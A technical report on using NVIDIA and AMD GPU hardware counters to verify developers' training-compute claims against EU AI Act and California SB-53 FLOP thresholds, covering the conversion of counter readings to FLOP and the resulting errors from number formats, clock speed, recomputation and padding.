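# Hardware FLOP counters as cooperative telemetry for verifying AI compute claims

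## Compute claims and the operations they count

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers do to produce an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. The largest language models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Training compute roughly indicates what a model will be able to do, and developers can estimate it before training ends, so lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used it to decide which models face the strictest duties.

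In each case the figure comes from the developer, and a regulator who doubts it has little to check it against. But the chips that did the work may hold a useful record. Most developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs), which contain hardware counters, small circuits that tally events such as the clock cycles in which one part of the chip was active. If the developer shares the readings, the regulator can compare them with the reported figure. How much the comparison proves depends on what the law counts, what the chip counts, and how fully the developer has described its work.

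### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models that carry "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, consolidated as at 27 July 2026), a model is presumed to have the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, and it must amend the threshold when technology makes it outdated. Whether the Commission will do so soon is unclear. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably exceed the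 threshold within months.

A provider that meets the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For the first year, the Commission could not enforce this requirement. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, which could in principle include counter readings, but the starting point remains the provider's own estimate.

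California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it need not state a compute total, so developers apply the threshold to themselves and the public sees at most the result.

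An early version of the same law required independent audits from 2030. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments removed that requirement and told the state's technology department to recommend changes of scope each year. In autumn 2026, two further laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a framework for AI auditing with independent verification organisations, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes. These organisations could one day check compute totals if a legislature asked them to.

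New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft bill from two members of the US House of Representatives that would stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at model development. A federal executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. That order was rescinded in January 2025, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

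### What the European Commission counts

A threshold in FLOP is only as definite as the rule for counting them. The most detailed official rule is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its general principle is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. An annex (European Commission, 2025) applies this principle to particular activities, sometimes with unexpected results.

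| Activity | Place in the EU total |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer threw away | Counted |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merged into the new one or used as its starting point | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | May be left out |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | May be left out |
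| Exploratory research and failed experiments | May be left out |
| Training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs | May be left out |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs in reinforcement learning | May be left out |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | May be left out |

The Commission counts compute used to generate data that is later discarded. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten.

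Many of these activities run on the same chips, sometimes in the same week. A counter records the arithmetic but not its purpose, so the reading for a whole data centre will usually exceed the legal total even when the developer has followed every rule. Somebody has to identify which operations count towards that total.

Providers may choose how to arrive at their estimate. The European Commission describes two approaches. The hardware-based approach multiplies four quantities:

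C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average utilisation, meaning the share of that peak which the chips reached. One worked example concerns a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50 percent, the result is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The hours come from the model's published documentation. The 50 percent is an assumption. Had the chips really averaged 35 percent, the answer would have been 4.6 × 10^23, and nothing in the published documentation would have revealed the difference. This is the gap that a measured reading could fill.

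The architecture-based approach estimates training compute by multiplying the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For many language models, this simplifies to six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, this gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

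Whichever method a provider uses, the Commission asks it to document its assumptions and to give a figure that, in its best judgement, is accurate within 30 percent of the reported estimate. All operations count equally regardless of numerical precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. With this margin, a provider that reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold, could have used slightly more than 10^25 and still be within the permitted error.

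California's definition names the stages of training to include but gives no rule on recomputation, auxiliary models or acceptable error. Two careful developers could therefore report different totals for identical runs, and a verifier would first have to find out which convention each had used.

### The parties and their honesty

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls the two sides of such a check the prover and the verifier. The prover develops the AI system and wants to show that it has followed the rules, while the verifier wants to find out whether it has. Here, the prover is whoever runs the chips and makes a claim about their use. The verifier might be a domestic regulator checking a company, or one state checking another under a treaty.

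The developer gives the verifier telemetry, which is data that a chip or its software reports about its own operation. Rahman and Tajdari used nine such readings, sampled once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Collecting them requires no access to the developer's code, data or model weights, which is much of their appeal to both sides, but none of them counts FLOP. To count FLOP, a verifier needs more specialised counters, chiefly tensor pipe activity, which is the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix units are executing.

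Shavit's prover is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking a rule and will break it if it can still appear compliant. A cooperative prover, by contrast, permits the readings and does not falsify them, though it may make errors or describe a job wrongly. There are at least four distinct cases between full honesty and fraud.

An *honest and accurate* prover has computed the total correctly and declared everything that the rule covers. The readings confirm its claim, so the verifier relies somewhat less on the prover's word but learns no new facts about the job.

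A developer can make a large error in its compute claim without intending to mislead. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, notes that chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one instruction. The usual convention counts this as two FLOP, but some profilers (programs that measure other programs) count one. A developer who relied on such a profiler for a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would report 8 × 10^24 and believe itself exempt from the EU's presumption. A hardware reading is well suited to catching this error because the mistake is in the developer's calculation and doesn't affect the chip's record.

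A developer can report accurate readings but declare only some of its training. Suppose it declares its pre-training run and supplies genuine readings for it, but leaves out a long period of reinforcement learning on another cluster, which both the EU and California count. The readings will match the declared job because both are accurate. To detect the omission, the verifier would have to learn about the other cluster, since better counters on the declared chips would not reveal it.

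A prover willing to falsify readings alters the numbers, or the software that delivers them, to support whatever it has declared. Agreement between the claim and the reading is then no evidence that the claim is true.

The falsifying prover is outside the cooperative case. The selective prover meets the definition because its readings are genuine and only its description is incomplete, but a verifier cannot tell it from an honest prover by looking at the declared job. Rahman and Tajdari study operators who try to disguise training as other work, but they assume that the operator cannot switch off the readings or feed in false ones, and they regard protection built into the hardware as the minimum condition for that assumption. Good results with a willing prover do not show that a method would work with an unwilling one.

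### From one multiplication to a training run

FLOP measures an amount of computational work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the rate at which that work is done. An H100 running at the peak rate above for a day would complete about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a matrix with M rows and K columns by one with K rows and N columns produces M × N results. Each result requires K multiplications and K − 1 additions, or about 2K operations, so the whole costs about

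2MNK FLOP.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, which an H100 running at its peak rate can complete in about 0.14 milliseconds.

The rule for a whole training run follows from this one. Suppose the first matrix holds M tokens, one per row, and the second holds the K × N weights of one layer of the model. Multiplying them takes 2MNK operations, or two per weight per token. Summed over all layers, the forward pass, in which the model turns its input into a prediction, takes 2ND operations, where N is now the number of parameters in the whole model and D is the number of training tokens.

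The backward pass computes how to change each weight to reduce the error. Each layer needs two multiplications of the same size as the one in the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other passes the error back to the layer beneath. These add 4ND, for a total of 6ND. The Commission's formula is the same, with P in place of N.

This rule is an approximation, and its exceptions matter when comparing it with a measurement. The Commission offers it for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Epoch AI lists other exceptions. The first layer can skip one of the two backward multiplications because no layer precedes it. A word embedding table holds parameters but performs no arithmetic, while a layer that uses the same parameters repeatedly performs more arithmetic than the rule predicts.

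Long inputs cause a larger departure from the formula. The attention step compares each token with the others in its context, so the operations per token grow with the context length while the parameter count stays fixed. In a standard transformer layer of width d, a context of L tokens increases the operations in the forward pass by a fraction of roughly L/(6d), or half that if each token attends only to earlier ones and the software skips the rest. At a width of 8,192 and an equal context length, the increase is between 8 and 17 percent. At the same width and a context of 131,072 tokens, attention takes more operations than everything else in the layer. The European Commission tries to exclude such cases by limiting the formula to models with many more parameters than a twelfth of the context length, but practically any language model passes that test, because it compares the context length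 with the parameter count instead of the width.

The count so far covers only model FLOP, the operations that the mathematics of the model requires, each counted once. Chips often perform more operations than this. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and storing all of them for a large model can take more memory than the chips have. Developers therefore often keep a few activations, discard the rest, and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass of 2ND operations, which raises the total from 6ND to about 8ND. Recomputing only some layers gives a total in between. Executed FLOP are the operations that the chip actually performs, including repeated ones and those spent on padding matrices to a convenient size.

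Recomputation can determine which side of a threshold a training run appears to fall on. By the 6ND rule, a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens would use 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. With full recomputation, its chips would execute 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, and an accurate counter would show a total well above the threshold. The developer would have broken no rule, since the Commission allows it to leave recomputation out, but a verifier who took the counter reading at face value would wrongly accuse it.

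Two measures of efficiency reflect the same distinction. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the model FLOP per second divided by the chips' peak FLOP/s. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) uses the same denominator but also counts the recomputed operations. If the run above took 28 days on 10,000 H100s, its MFU was 40 percent and its HFU 53 percent. The Commission's hardware formula includes "GPU utilisation" without specifying which measure to use, and its total excludes recomputation only if MFU is used. The figure labelled "GPU utilisation" in NVIDIA's management software measures how much of the time the chip was doing any work at all, which is different from both MFU and HFU.

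Developers who have not measured utilisation must guess it. Among the older projects that Epoch AI collected, reported utilisation ranged from 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5 percent for Google's LaMDA. Choosing the wrong end of that range changes the compute estimate by more than a factor of two, far outside the Commission's 30 percent margin.

### From a matching count to a true claim

Suppose a prover declares a training job. The verifier calculates the expected count of FLOP the job should have executed, and the hardware counters provide a measured count. The two agree within a tolerance, which is the largest gap the verifier will accept without further inquiry. Concluding that the claim is true depends on five premises.

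1. **Counter readings convert accurately into FLOP.** The most useful counters record activity, not individual additions and multiplications, so a calculation stands between the reading and the total.

2. **The expected count is right.** It has to describe what the chips should have executed. A verifier who expects 6ND from a run with full recomputation will find an honest prover a third too high.

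3. **The tolerance is smaller than the discrepancy that matters.** If the verifier accepts gaps of 15 percent, an undeclared tenth of the work can pass unnoticed. Near a legal threshold even a smaller omission may be decisive.

4. **The readings cover all the chips used and belong to the declared job.** Selective declaration does its damage here, but so can an honest mix-up over which machines ran which job.

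5. **The readings are what the chips recorded.** With a cooperative prover this holds by assumption. With any other it needs support, for instance from attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by the device about its identity, firmware or configuration.

A mismatch shows that some premise is wrong, but not which one, because a poor conversion factor and an undeclared fine-tuning run can produce gaps of the same size. A match does not guarantee that every premise holds either, because errors can cancel. For example, a run that recomputes all its activations performs 8ND operations. If the verifier overlooks the recomputation and expects 6ND, a conversion that reads 25 percent low would make the measurement match.

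## What GPU counters record and how a FLOP total is computed from them

During ordinary work, NVIDIA's GPUs report percentages, clock speeds and cycle counts rather than a running total of FLOP, so anyone who wants a total has to calculate it. The calculation is short, but a wrong assumption about a job's number format can double or halve the result.

### Sources of readings

The simplest readings come from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a software interface included with the GPU's driver. It supplied the nine signals Rahman and Tajdari used. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 offers these signals without special configuration, and polling them once a second did not measurably slow the monitored work.

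"GPU utilisation", the most tempting of the nine to use for estimating FLOP, cannot be converted into FLOP by any fixed factor. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period in which at least one kernel was executing. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices, and the sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. A kernel that uses a small part of the chip produces the same 100 percent as one that fills it.

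More useful counters are inside the chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that a GPU divides its work among. An H100 has 132 SMs, each with Tensor Cores, which multiply matrices, and CUDA cores, which do general arithmetic. Operators read the SM counters with NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a program for monitoring clusters.

Tensor pipe activity is the counter that matters for a FLOP total. NVIDIA's *Profiling* describes it as an average over a time interval, so a value of 0.2 might mean that a fifth of the SMs ran at full rate for the whole interval, or that all of them ran at full rate for a fifth of it. An engineer looking for a bottleneck would want to know which, but a verifier doesn't need to, because both cases produce the same number of operations.

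DCGM supplies one reading per second by default and at most ten per second. NVIDIA describes the overhead as low. Reading the counters requires administrator rights, so whoever runs the machine normally has to collect the data.

Even a willing operator's record may have gaps. Some older chips cannot read every counter at once, so DCGM alternates between groups of counters and estimates each from samples. DCGM can also conflict with the profilers that developers use to speed up their code. NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM while a profiler runs, and during the pause DCGM records blanks for every GPU it monitors on that server. An afternoon of profiling could therefore leave that afternoon missing from the record.

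Monitoring works better on the H100 and later chips. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling* reference for programmers, DCGM reads the counters on these chips through a newer part of NVML called GPU Performance Monitoring (GPM), which captures them all together. The monitoring software takes two samples, and NVML calculates the averages between them. NVIDIA's *GPM Functions* advises spacing the samples more than 100 milliseconds apart. The underlying counters run continuously, so a burst of work between samples still appears in the result. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) of RWTH Aachen University reported no interference between GPM and other profiling tools.

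When that work was presented in January, software could obtain only the averages, not the counts behind them. NVIDIA's *Change Log* records that version 595 of NVML added "raw metrics" to GPM. The current list, NVIDIA's *GPM Enums*, includes the SM cycles elapsed since the last reboot and the tensor activity over the same period. A verifier could read these before and after a job and subtract, as with an electricity meter, but the result would still be a count of cycles, not operations.

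Kernel profilers can count operations directly. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute examines a program one kernel at a time and can report how many tensor operations each kernel executed in a given number format. This profiling is far too slow to run continuously. Rahman and Tajdari reported that WAVE, a monitoring system that reads 24 of these counters for each kernel, added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to running time, so a job that normally takes one day would take between 13 and 54 days. A developer could still profile a few seconds of a job to count the operations in one training step.

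| Source | What it reports | How often | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic NVML readings | Share of time in which any kernel was running; power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use | Sample period of 1/6 to 1 second | None measurable at one reading per second |
| DCGM and GPM | Share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores were active; with recent software, cumulative activity since reboot | Every second by default in DCGM; every 0.1 seconds at most | Low overhead; DCGM needs administrator rights |
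| Nsight Compute | Operations that each kernel executed, by number format | Once per kernel | 1,200 to 5,300 percent more running time in one monitoring system |

Of these, only the DCGM and GPM counters both have low enough overhead to run throughout a job and track the arithmetic closely enough to support a FLOP total.

### From active cycles to FLOP

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough account of the conversion. All five researchers work at NVIDIA and wanted to find wasted capacity in the company's own clusters, not to verify anyone's claims. Their measure, overall FLOP utilisation (OFU), needs only tensor pipe activity and clock speed.

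Suppose that the tensor pipe is active in 60 percent of cycles. Each SM of an H100 can perform 4,096 FLOP per cycle on 16-bit numbers, so it averages about 2,460. Tensor pipe activity (TPA) is therefore roughly the achieved share of the peak work per cycle:

TPA ≈ actual FLOP per cycle / peak FLOP per cycle

The relation is approximate because it treats every active cycle as a full one.

The peak speed of a chip is a rate per second, however, and the length of a cycle varies. A GPU raises and lowers its clock many times a second to stay within its limits on power and temperature. At a lower clock speed, each cycle delivers the same work, but fewer cycles fit into a second. Pedersen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the activity by the clock speed as a share of its maximum:

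OFU = TPA × f / f_max

where f is the SM clock speed and f_max is the maximum clock speed of the Tensor Cores. OFU is then the share of the chip's peak FLOP/s that the job achieved.

To turn the share into a rate, the verifier needs the peak itself, which is the number of SMs times the FLOP per cycle of each SM times the maximum clock speed. For an H100 and 16-bit numbers, this is

132 × 4,096 × 1,830,000,000 ≈ 989 trillion FLOP/s,

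which agrees with NVIDIA's published specification. Multiplying OFU by the peak and by the length of the interval gives the FLOP in that interval. The verifier then adds up all the intervals and all the chips.

Suppose an H100's tensor pipe activity averages 0.60 over a day, with its clock steady at 1,647 MHz. That clock speed is 90 percent of the 1,830 MHz maximum, so OFU is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. If all the work used 16-bit numbers, the chip averaged 0.54 × 989 = 534 trillion FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is about 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just under 22 days.

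The calculation is simpler with cumulative counts, because they record cycles directly and no clock speed is needed. In the example, the tensor pipe of each SM was active for about 8.5 × 10^13 cycles over the day. Multiplying by 132 SMs and 4,096 FLOP per cycle again gives 4.6 × 10^19. NVIDIA's one-line descriptions don't specify whether the counts are sums or averages over the SMs, so a verifier would first have to run a multiplication of known size and check the counter's reading against it. Pedersen and colleagues tested the percentages but not the cumulative counts.

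Whichever way a verifier calculates the FLOP total, it counts all executed FLOP, including recomputation, because the Tensor Cores are just as busy when they repeat a calculation. Pedersen and colleagues present OFU as an estimate of MFU, but for a job with heavy recomputation it will be closer to HFU.

### The mix of number formats

Numeric precision can cause by far the largest error. Developers choose how many bits to use for each number, and shorter numbers allow more operations per cycle. Compared with its speed in 16-bit formats, an H100 is twice as fast in FP8, an 8-bit format, and half as fast in TF32, NVIDIA's faster substitute for ordinary 32-bit numbers. Tensor pipe activity is the same in each case because the counter records only that the pipe was busy, not the format of the numbers it was multiplying.

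| Format on the H100 | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | FLOP per day at an OFU of 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 494.5 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| FP16 or BF16 (16-bit) | 989 | 4.6 × 10^19 |
| FP8 | 1,978 | 9.2 × 10^19 |

OFU's independence from format is an advantage for Pedersen and colleagues, who want to measure how hard a chip is working without needing any information about the job. A verifier who wants a total in FLOP has to get the format from another source. Without it, the total is uncertain by a factor of four on an H100 and by a factor of eight on the GB200, a newer NVIDIA product that also supports a 4-bit format called NVFP4.

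Many training runs mix formats, which calls for an average peak. Pedersen and colleagues use

P_eff = ΣF_i / Σ(F_i / P_i)

where F_i is the number of FLOP executed in format i and P_i is the chip's peak in that format. This average gives the slower formats extra weight because they take longer to do the same number of operations. If an H100 does 80 percent of its operations in FP8 and 20 percent in BF16, the effective peak is about 1,648 trillion FLOP/s, and an OFU of 0.54 means 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A verifier who assumed 16-bit numbers throughout would arrive at a total 40 percent too low, and one who assumed FP8 throughout would be 20 percent too high. The first mistake exceeds the 30 percent margin that the European Commission allows for the provider's own estimate.

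The formula is also slightly circular for a verifier, because it requires the FLOP in each format, which is part of what the verifier is trying to establish. Only the ratios between the F_i affect the result, so the proportions are enough, but the prover declares them.

Hardware counters can partly confirm the declared number format. NVIDIA's GPM list separates tensor activity by instruction type, including half-precision, double-precision and integer, which would expose a job that ran mostly on integers when the developer had declared floating-point work. But the list has no separate entry for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers, the formats in which a mistake would matter most. The instruction type also may not match the declared format. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses a kernel for each multiplication, and Pedersen and colleagues found that it may send TF32 work to kernels that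 rely heavily on the 16-bit pipeline.

The conversion is fairly accurate once the format is known. Pedersen and colleagues ran large multiplications on a GB200 in several formats, measured how much faster each was than TF32, and then derived the same speed-ups from OFU and the peak rates. The measured speed-ups were 1.78 for BF16, 3.27 for FP8 and 6.10 for NVFP4, and the derived ones were 1.85, 3.51 and 6.75. The researchers treat this as agreement, which is fair for monitoring efficiency, but the derived figures are 4, 7 and 11 percent too high, and the error grows as the formats get shorter. This may be partly because the shortest formats need extra scaling factors for each block of numbers, and handling these takes work that doesn't count toward the useful total.

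### Errors from the clock

A verifier who assumed the maximum clock speed instead of measuring it would usually overestimate the FLOP total. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large BF16 multiplication continuously on an H100, the clock averaged 1,352 MHz, about 74 percent of the Tensor Cores' maximum, so assuming the maximum would have inflated the FLOP total by 35 percent.

An example in NVIDIA's DCGM documentation may show the same effect. A test program keeps the Tensor Cores of an A100, the H100's predecessor, active for 93 percent of cycles and achieves about 253 trillion FLOP/s. At the A100's published peak of 312 trillion, 93 percent activity would give about 290 trillion. A reduced clock would explain the difference, but the example does not include a clock reading.

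Including the clock creates two smaller problems. The first is that the Tensor Cores and the SM clock can have different maximum speeds. On the H100, the Tensor Cores run at up to 1,830 MHz in the formats common in AI, while the SM clock can reach 1,980 MHz. DCGM reports the maximum SM clock in a field listed in NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, and a verifier might reasonably use it as f_max. With the published peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, which assumes 1,830 MHz, the total would then be 7.6 percent too low. The error disappears if the verifier calculates the peak from the same clock speed, because f_max then cancels out. NVIDIA has not published a separate Tensor Core speed for the GB200. Pedersen and colleagues used the SM maximum of 2,062 MHz and obtained a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, which matches the specification.

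The other problem is that tensor pipe activity is a true average over the interval, while the clock reading is a snapshot. In the H100 run above, the clock ranged from 1,201 to 1,558 MHz, so a single reading could be off by 11 percent in one direction or 15 percent in the other. These errors average out quickly. Pedersen and colleagues took readings from a GB200 every second for 3,000 seconds, then checked how much the result changed when they kept fewer of them. With one reading every 30 seconds, the 95 percent confidence interval stayed within 0.22 percentage points on an OFU of about 55 percent, a relative error of 0.4 percent. They advise against longer intervals because DCGM averages tensor activity over 30 seconds at most.

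Jobs that stop and start are harder to measure than those tests, which kept the GPU busy throughout. An idle GPU may drop to a few hundred megahertz, so idle time contributes very few cycles to an average over cycles. Suppose that in one 30-second interval a chip works for 15 seconds at 1,800 MHz with an activity of 0.8, then idles for 15 seconds at 345 MHz. The reported activity is 0.67 rather than the time average of 0.4, because most of the cycles fell in the busy half. The formula then gives an OFU of 0.66 if the clock snapshot falls in the busy half and 0.13 if it falls in the idle half, while the correct figure is 0.39. Over many intervals these results average to the right answer, but a verifier should not trust a handful of readings from such a job.

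Wassermann and colleagues met this effect when they compared GPM readings with those of the Nsight Compute profiler for a chemistry program and the HPL and SPEChpc 2021 benchmarks, all on a single GPU. The raw GPM values for SM utilisation and SM occupancy (two measures of how fully a job uses the SMs) differed from the profiler's by 28.35 and 8.74 percentage points on average. Part of the gap arose because the profiler measures only while a kernel is running. After they corrected for idle time and changes in clock speed, the differences fell to 2.31 and 0.95 points. They did not run this comparison for tensor activity, but they noticed that it seemed to depend on the clock in the same way.

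The cumulative counters should avoid the sampling problem because they don't need a clock reading. So they may suit verification better than the percentages Pedersen and colleagues used to build OFU, as long as someone accounts for every reboot.

### Padding and work outside the Tensor Cores

A GPU multiplies large matrices by dividing the result into rectangular tiles and giving each tile to a group of threads. If the result does not divide evenly, the software fills out the last tiles with zeros and the Tensor Cores process them in full. One common kernel uses tiles of 256 by 160. A result of 4,096 by 4,096 is exactly 16 tiles high but 25.6 tiles wide, so the chip computes 26 columns of tiles and does 1.6 percent more work than the 2MNK formula predicts. Many kernels also group tiles into clusters and round up to a whole number of clusters. If the clusters are two tiles high and the result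 needs 17 rows of tiles, the chip computes 18.

Pedersen and colleagues measured this overhead with Nsight Compute on both chips, using square matrices with sides of up to 16,384. For sides of at least 4,096 that were multiples of 128, it averaged 2 to 3 percent and never exceeded about 9 percent. For arbitrary sides of at least 4,096, it averaged about 5 percent and reached 12 percent. For sides below 512, it could exceed 50 percent, but training large models rarely involves matrices that small.

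Padded operations are executed FLOP, so they cause an error only when a verifier compares the reading with a count of model FLOP. The verifier can avoid this error by including the padding in the expected count, which is easy for some kernels. NVIDIA's most common family of kernels encodes the tile and cluster sizes in each kernel's name. Pedersen and colleagues used these sizes to predict the executed count to within 1,000 FLOP in every case they tested, even though large multiplications take many billions. For other kernels, somebody has to inspect the kernel while it runs to find all the necessary sizes.

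The last error works in the opposite direction, because OFU ignores the CUDA cores, which handle tasks such as normalisation and the functions between matrix multiplications. This hardly matters for language models. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8 percent of the FLOP in one layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for such models.

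For other work, the omission could be large relative to the total. A simulation that used only the CUDA cores would have an OFU of zero however busy it was. The absolute amount omitted is limited, because an H100's SM can perform at most 256 FLOP per cycle on 32-bit numbers outside the Tensor Cores. That is about 67 trillion FLOP/s for the whole chip, or 7 percent of its 16-bit tensor peak. DCGM also has activity counters for the CUDA cores, so a verifier could add their contribution in the same way.

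### Tests on known multiplications

The individual errors could add up or offset one another, so Pedersen and colleagues also tested the whole calculation on work whose size they knew exactly. For each of seven combinations of chip and format, they generated 500 matrix multiplications with random dimensions and ran each for five minutes. They compared OFU with the true utilisation, calculated from the 2MNK formula and the elapsed time. Then they used Nsight Compute to count the operations each multiplication actually executed, corrected OFU for padding, and compared again.

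| Chip and format | Mean error before correction (percentage points) | Mean error after correction | Within 2 points before | Within 2 points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 64% | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 44% | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 73% | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 86% | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 65% | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 96% | 100% |
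| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 87% | 95% |

On the H100, the correction removed nearly all of the error in FP16 and FP8, so padding must have caused almost all of it. On the GB200, the correction made little difference except in TF32, and the FP8 result became slightly worse. OFU was still about one point too low after correction, which the researchers attribute to their very frequent sampling. Before correction, this error had partly cancelled the increase caused by padding.

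These errors are in percentage points of the chip's peak, so the relative error in a FLOP total is larger. An error of one point is about 2 percent of the total when OFU is 54 percent, and 4 percent when OFU is 25 percent, the average across the production jobs that NVIDIA studied. Both are much smaller than the error from assuming the wrong number format.

The test conditions were also more favourable than a verifier could expect. The researchers took 10,000 readings a second, while a data centre might keep one every 30 seconds. Each test repeated a single matrix multiplication, with no pauses for chips to exchange data. The researchers knew the number format, and correcting for padding required the exact dimensions of every matrix, which the developer would have to supply on a real job. The tests show that the conversion from cycles to FLOP is sound on these two chips when the verifier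 has the right information about the work.

### Counters on other companies' chips

AMD's counters come closer to a direct count of operations. For the MI200 and MI300 data-centre GPUs, AMD's *List of Available Metrics* includes the number of 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit operations executed and the utilisation of the matrix units. A verifier with these counts would not need a clock speed or peak rate to estimate the FLOP total, and would also learn something about the mix of number formats.

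AMD's counters are off by default, and the hardware supports only one profiler at a time, so developers who want to profile their own code must switch them off, much as they must with DCGM. AMD's list of counters has no entry for 8-bit operations, and its brief descriptions do not specify whether a combined multiplication and addition counts as one operation or two, the same ambiguity that can halve a developer's own estimate. AMD gives no accuracy figures, so a verifier would want to repeat NVIDIA's matrix tests on these chips before relying on the totals.

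Google trains its models on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and has published utilisation figures for one generation, the TPU v4. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Google used a method similar to the usual one for MFU, which calculates the FLOP from the model's architecture. Such a figure depends on the developer's own description of the model, so it cannot be used to check that description independently.

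## How an expected count is set for a declared job

A verifier can calculate the expected count for a job from the model's design or measure it on part of the job. It can also use a recorded pattern of chip activity instead of a count. These methods differ in how much the prover has to disclose.

| Method | What the prover discloses | What the verifier obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Parameter count, layer sizes, context length, training tokens, recomputation settings | Model FLOP and an estimate of executed FLOP |
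| Software counter in the training framework | The counter's log, plus its code if the verifier wants to check the calculation | Usually model FLOP for the steps that ran |
| Short reference run | Training code, configuration and suitable data | Executed FLOP per step, including recomputation and padding |
| Re-execution of sampled segments | Saved copies of the model, the data used between them, settings and random seeds | Executed FLOP for actual parts of the job |
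| Signature | Temporary access to the code while the chips run it | A pattern to match, with no FLOP total |

### Formulas and software counters

The 6ND rule estimates model FLOP from only the number of parameters and the number of tokens. To convert that estimate to executed FLOP, the verifier also has to know which activations the developer recomputes. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models for robotics and other physical tasks, describes avoiding some of the extra computation of full recomputation by storing the results that take the most operations to recompute per byte of memory they occupy. Attention outputs rank highest on that measure, so the developers store them first.

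*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes an older method that does nearly the opposite, recomputing the attention step and little else. Developers call both methods "selective", so a declaration that uses only that word isn't enough to set the expected count.

Published formulas also need checking. For a layer of width d and a context of L tokens, the 2022 paper gives the ratio of executed to model FLOP as about 1 + L/(6d), but its own operation counts imply a smaller ratio. Excluding attention, a training step takes 72d² operations per token in each layer. Recomputing attention adds 4Ld, which is L/(18d) of that count. At a width of 12,288 and a context of 4,096, the increase is 1.9 percent, while the published ratio gives 5.6 percent.

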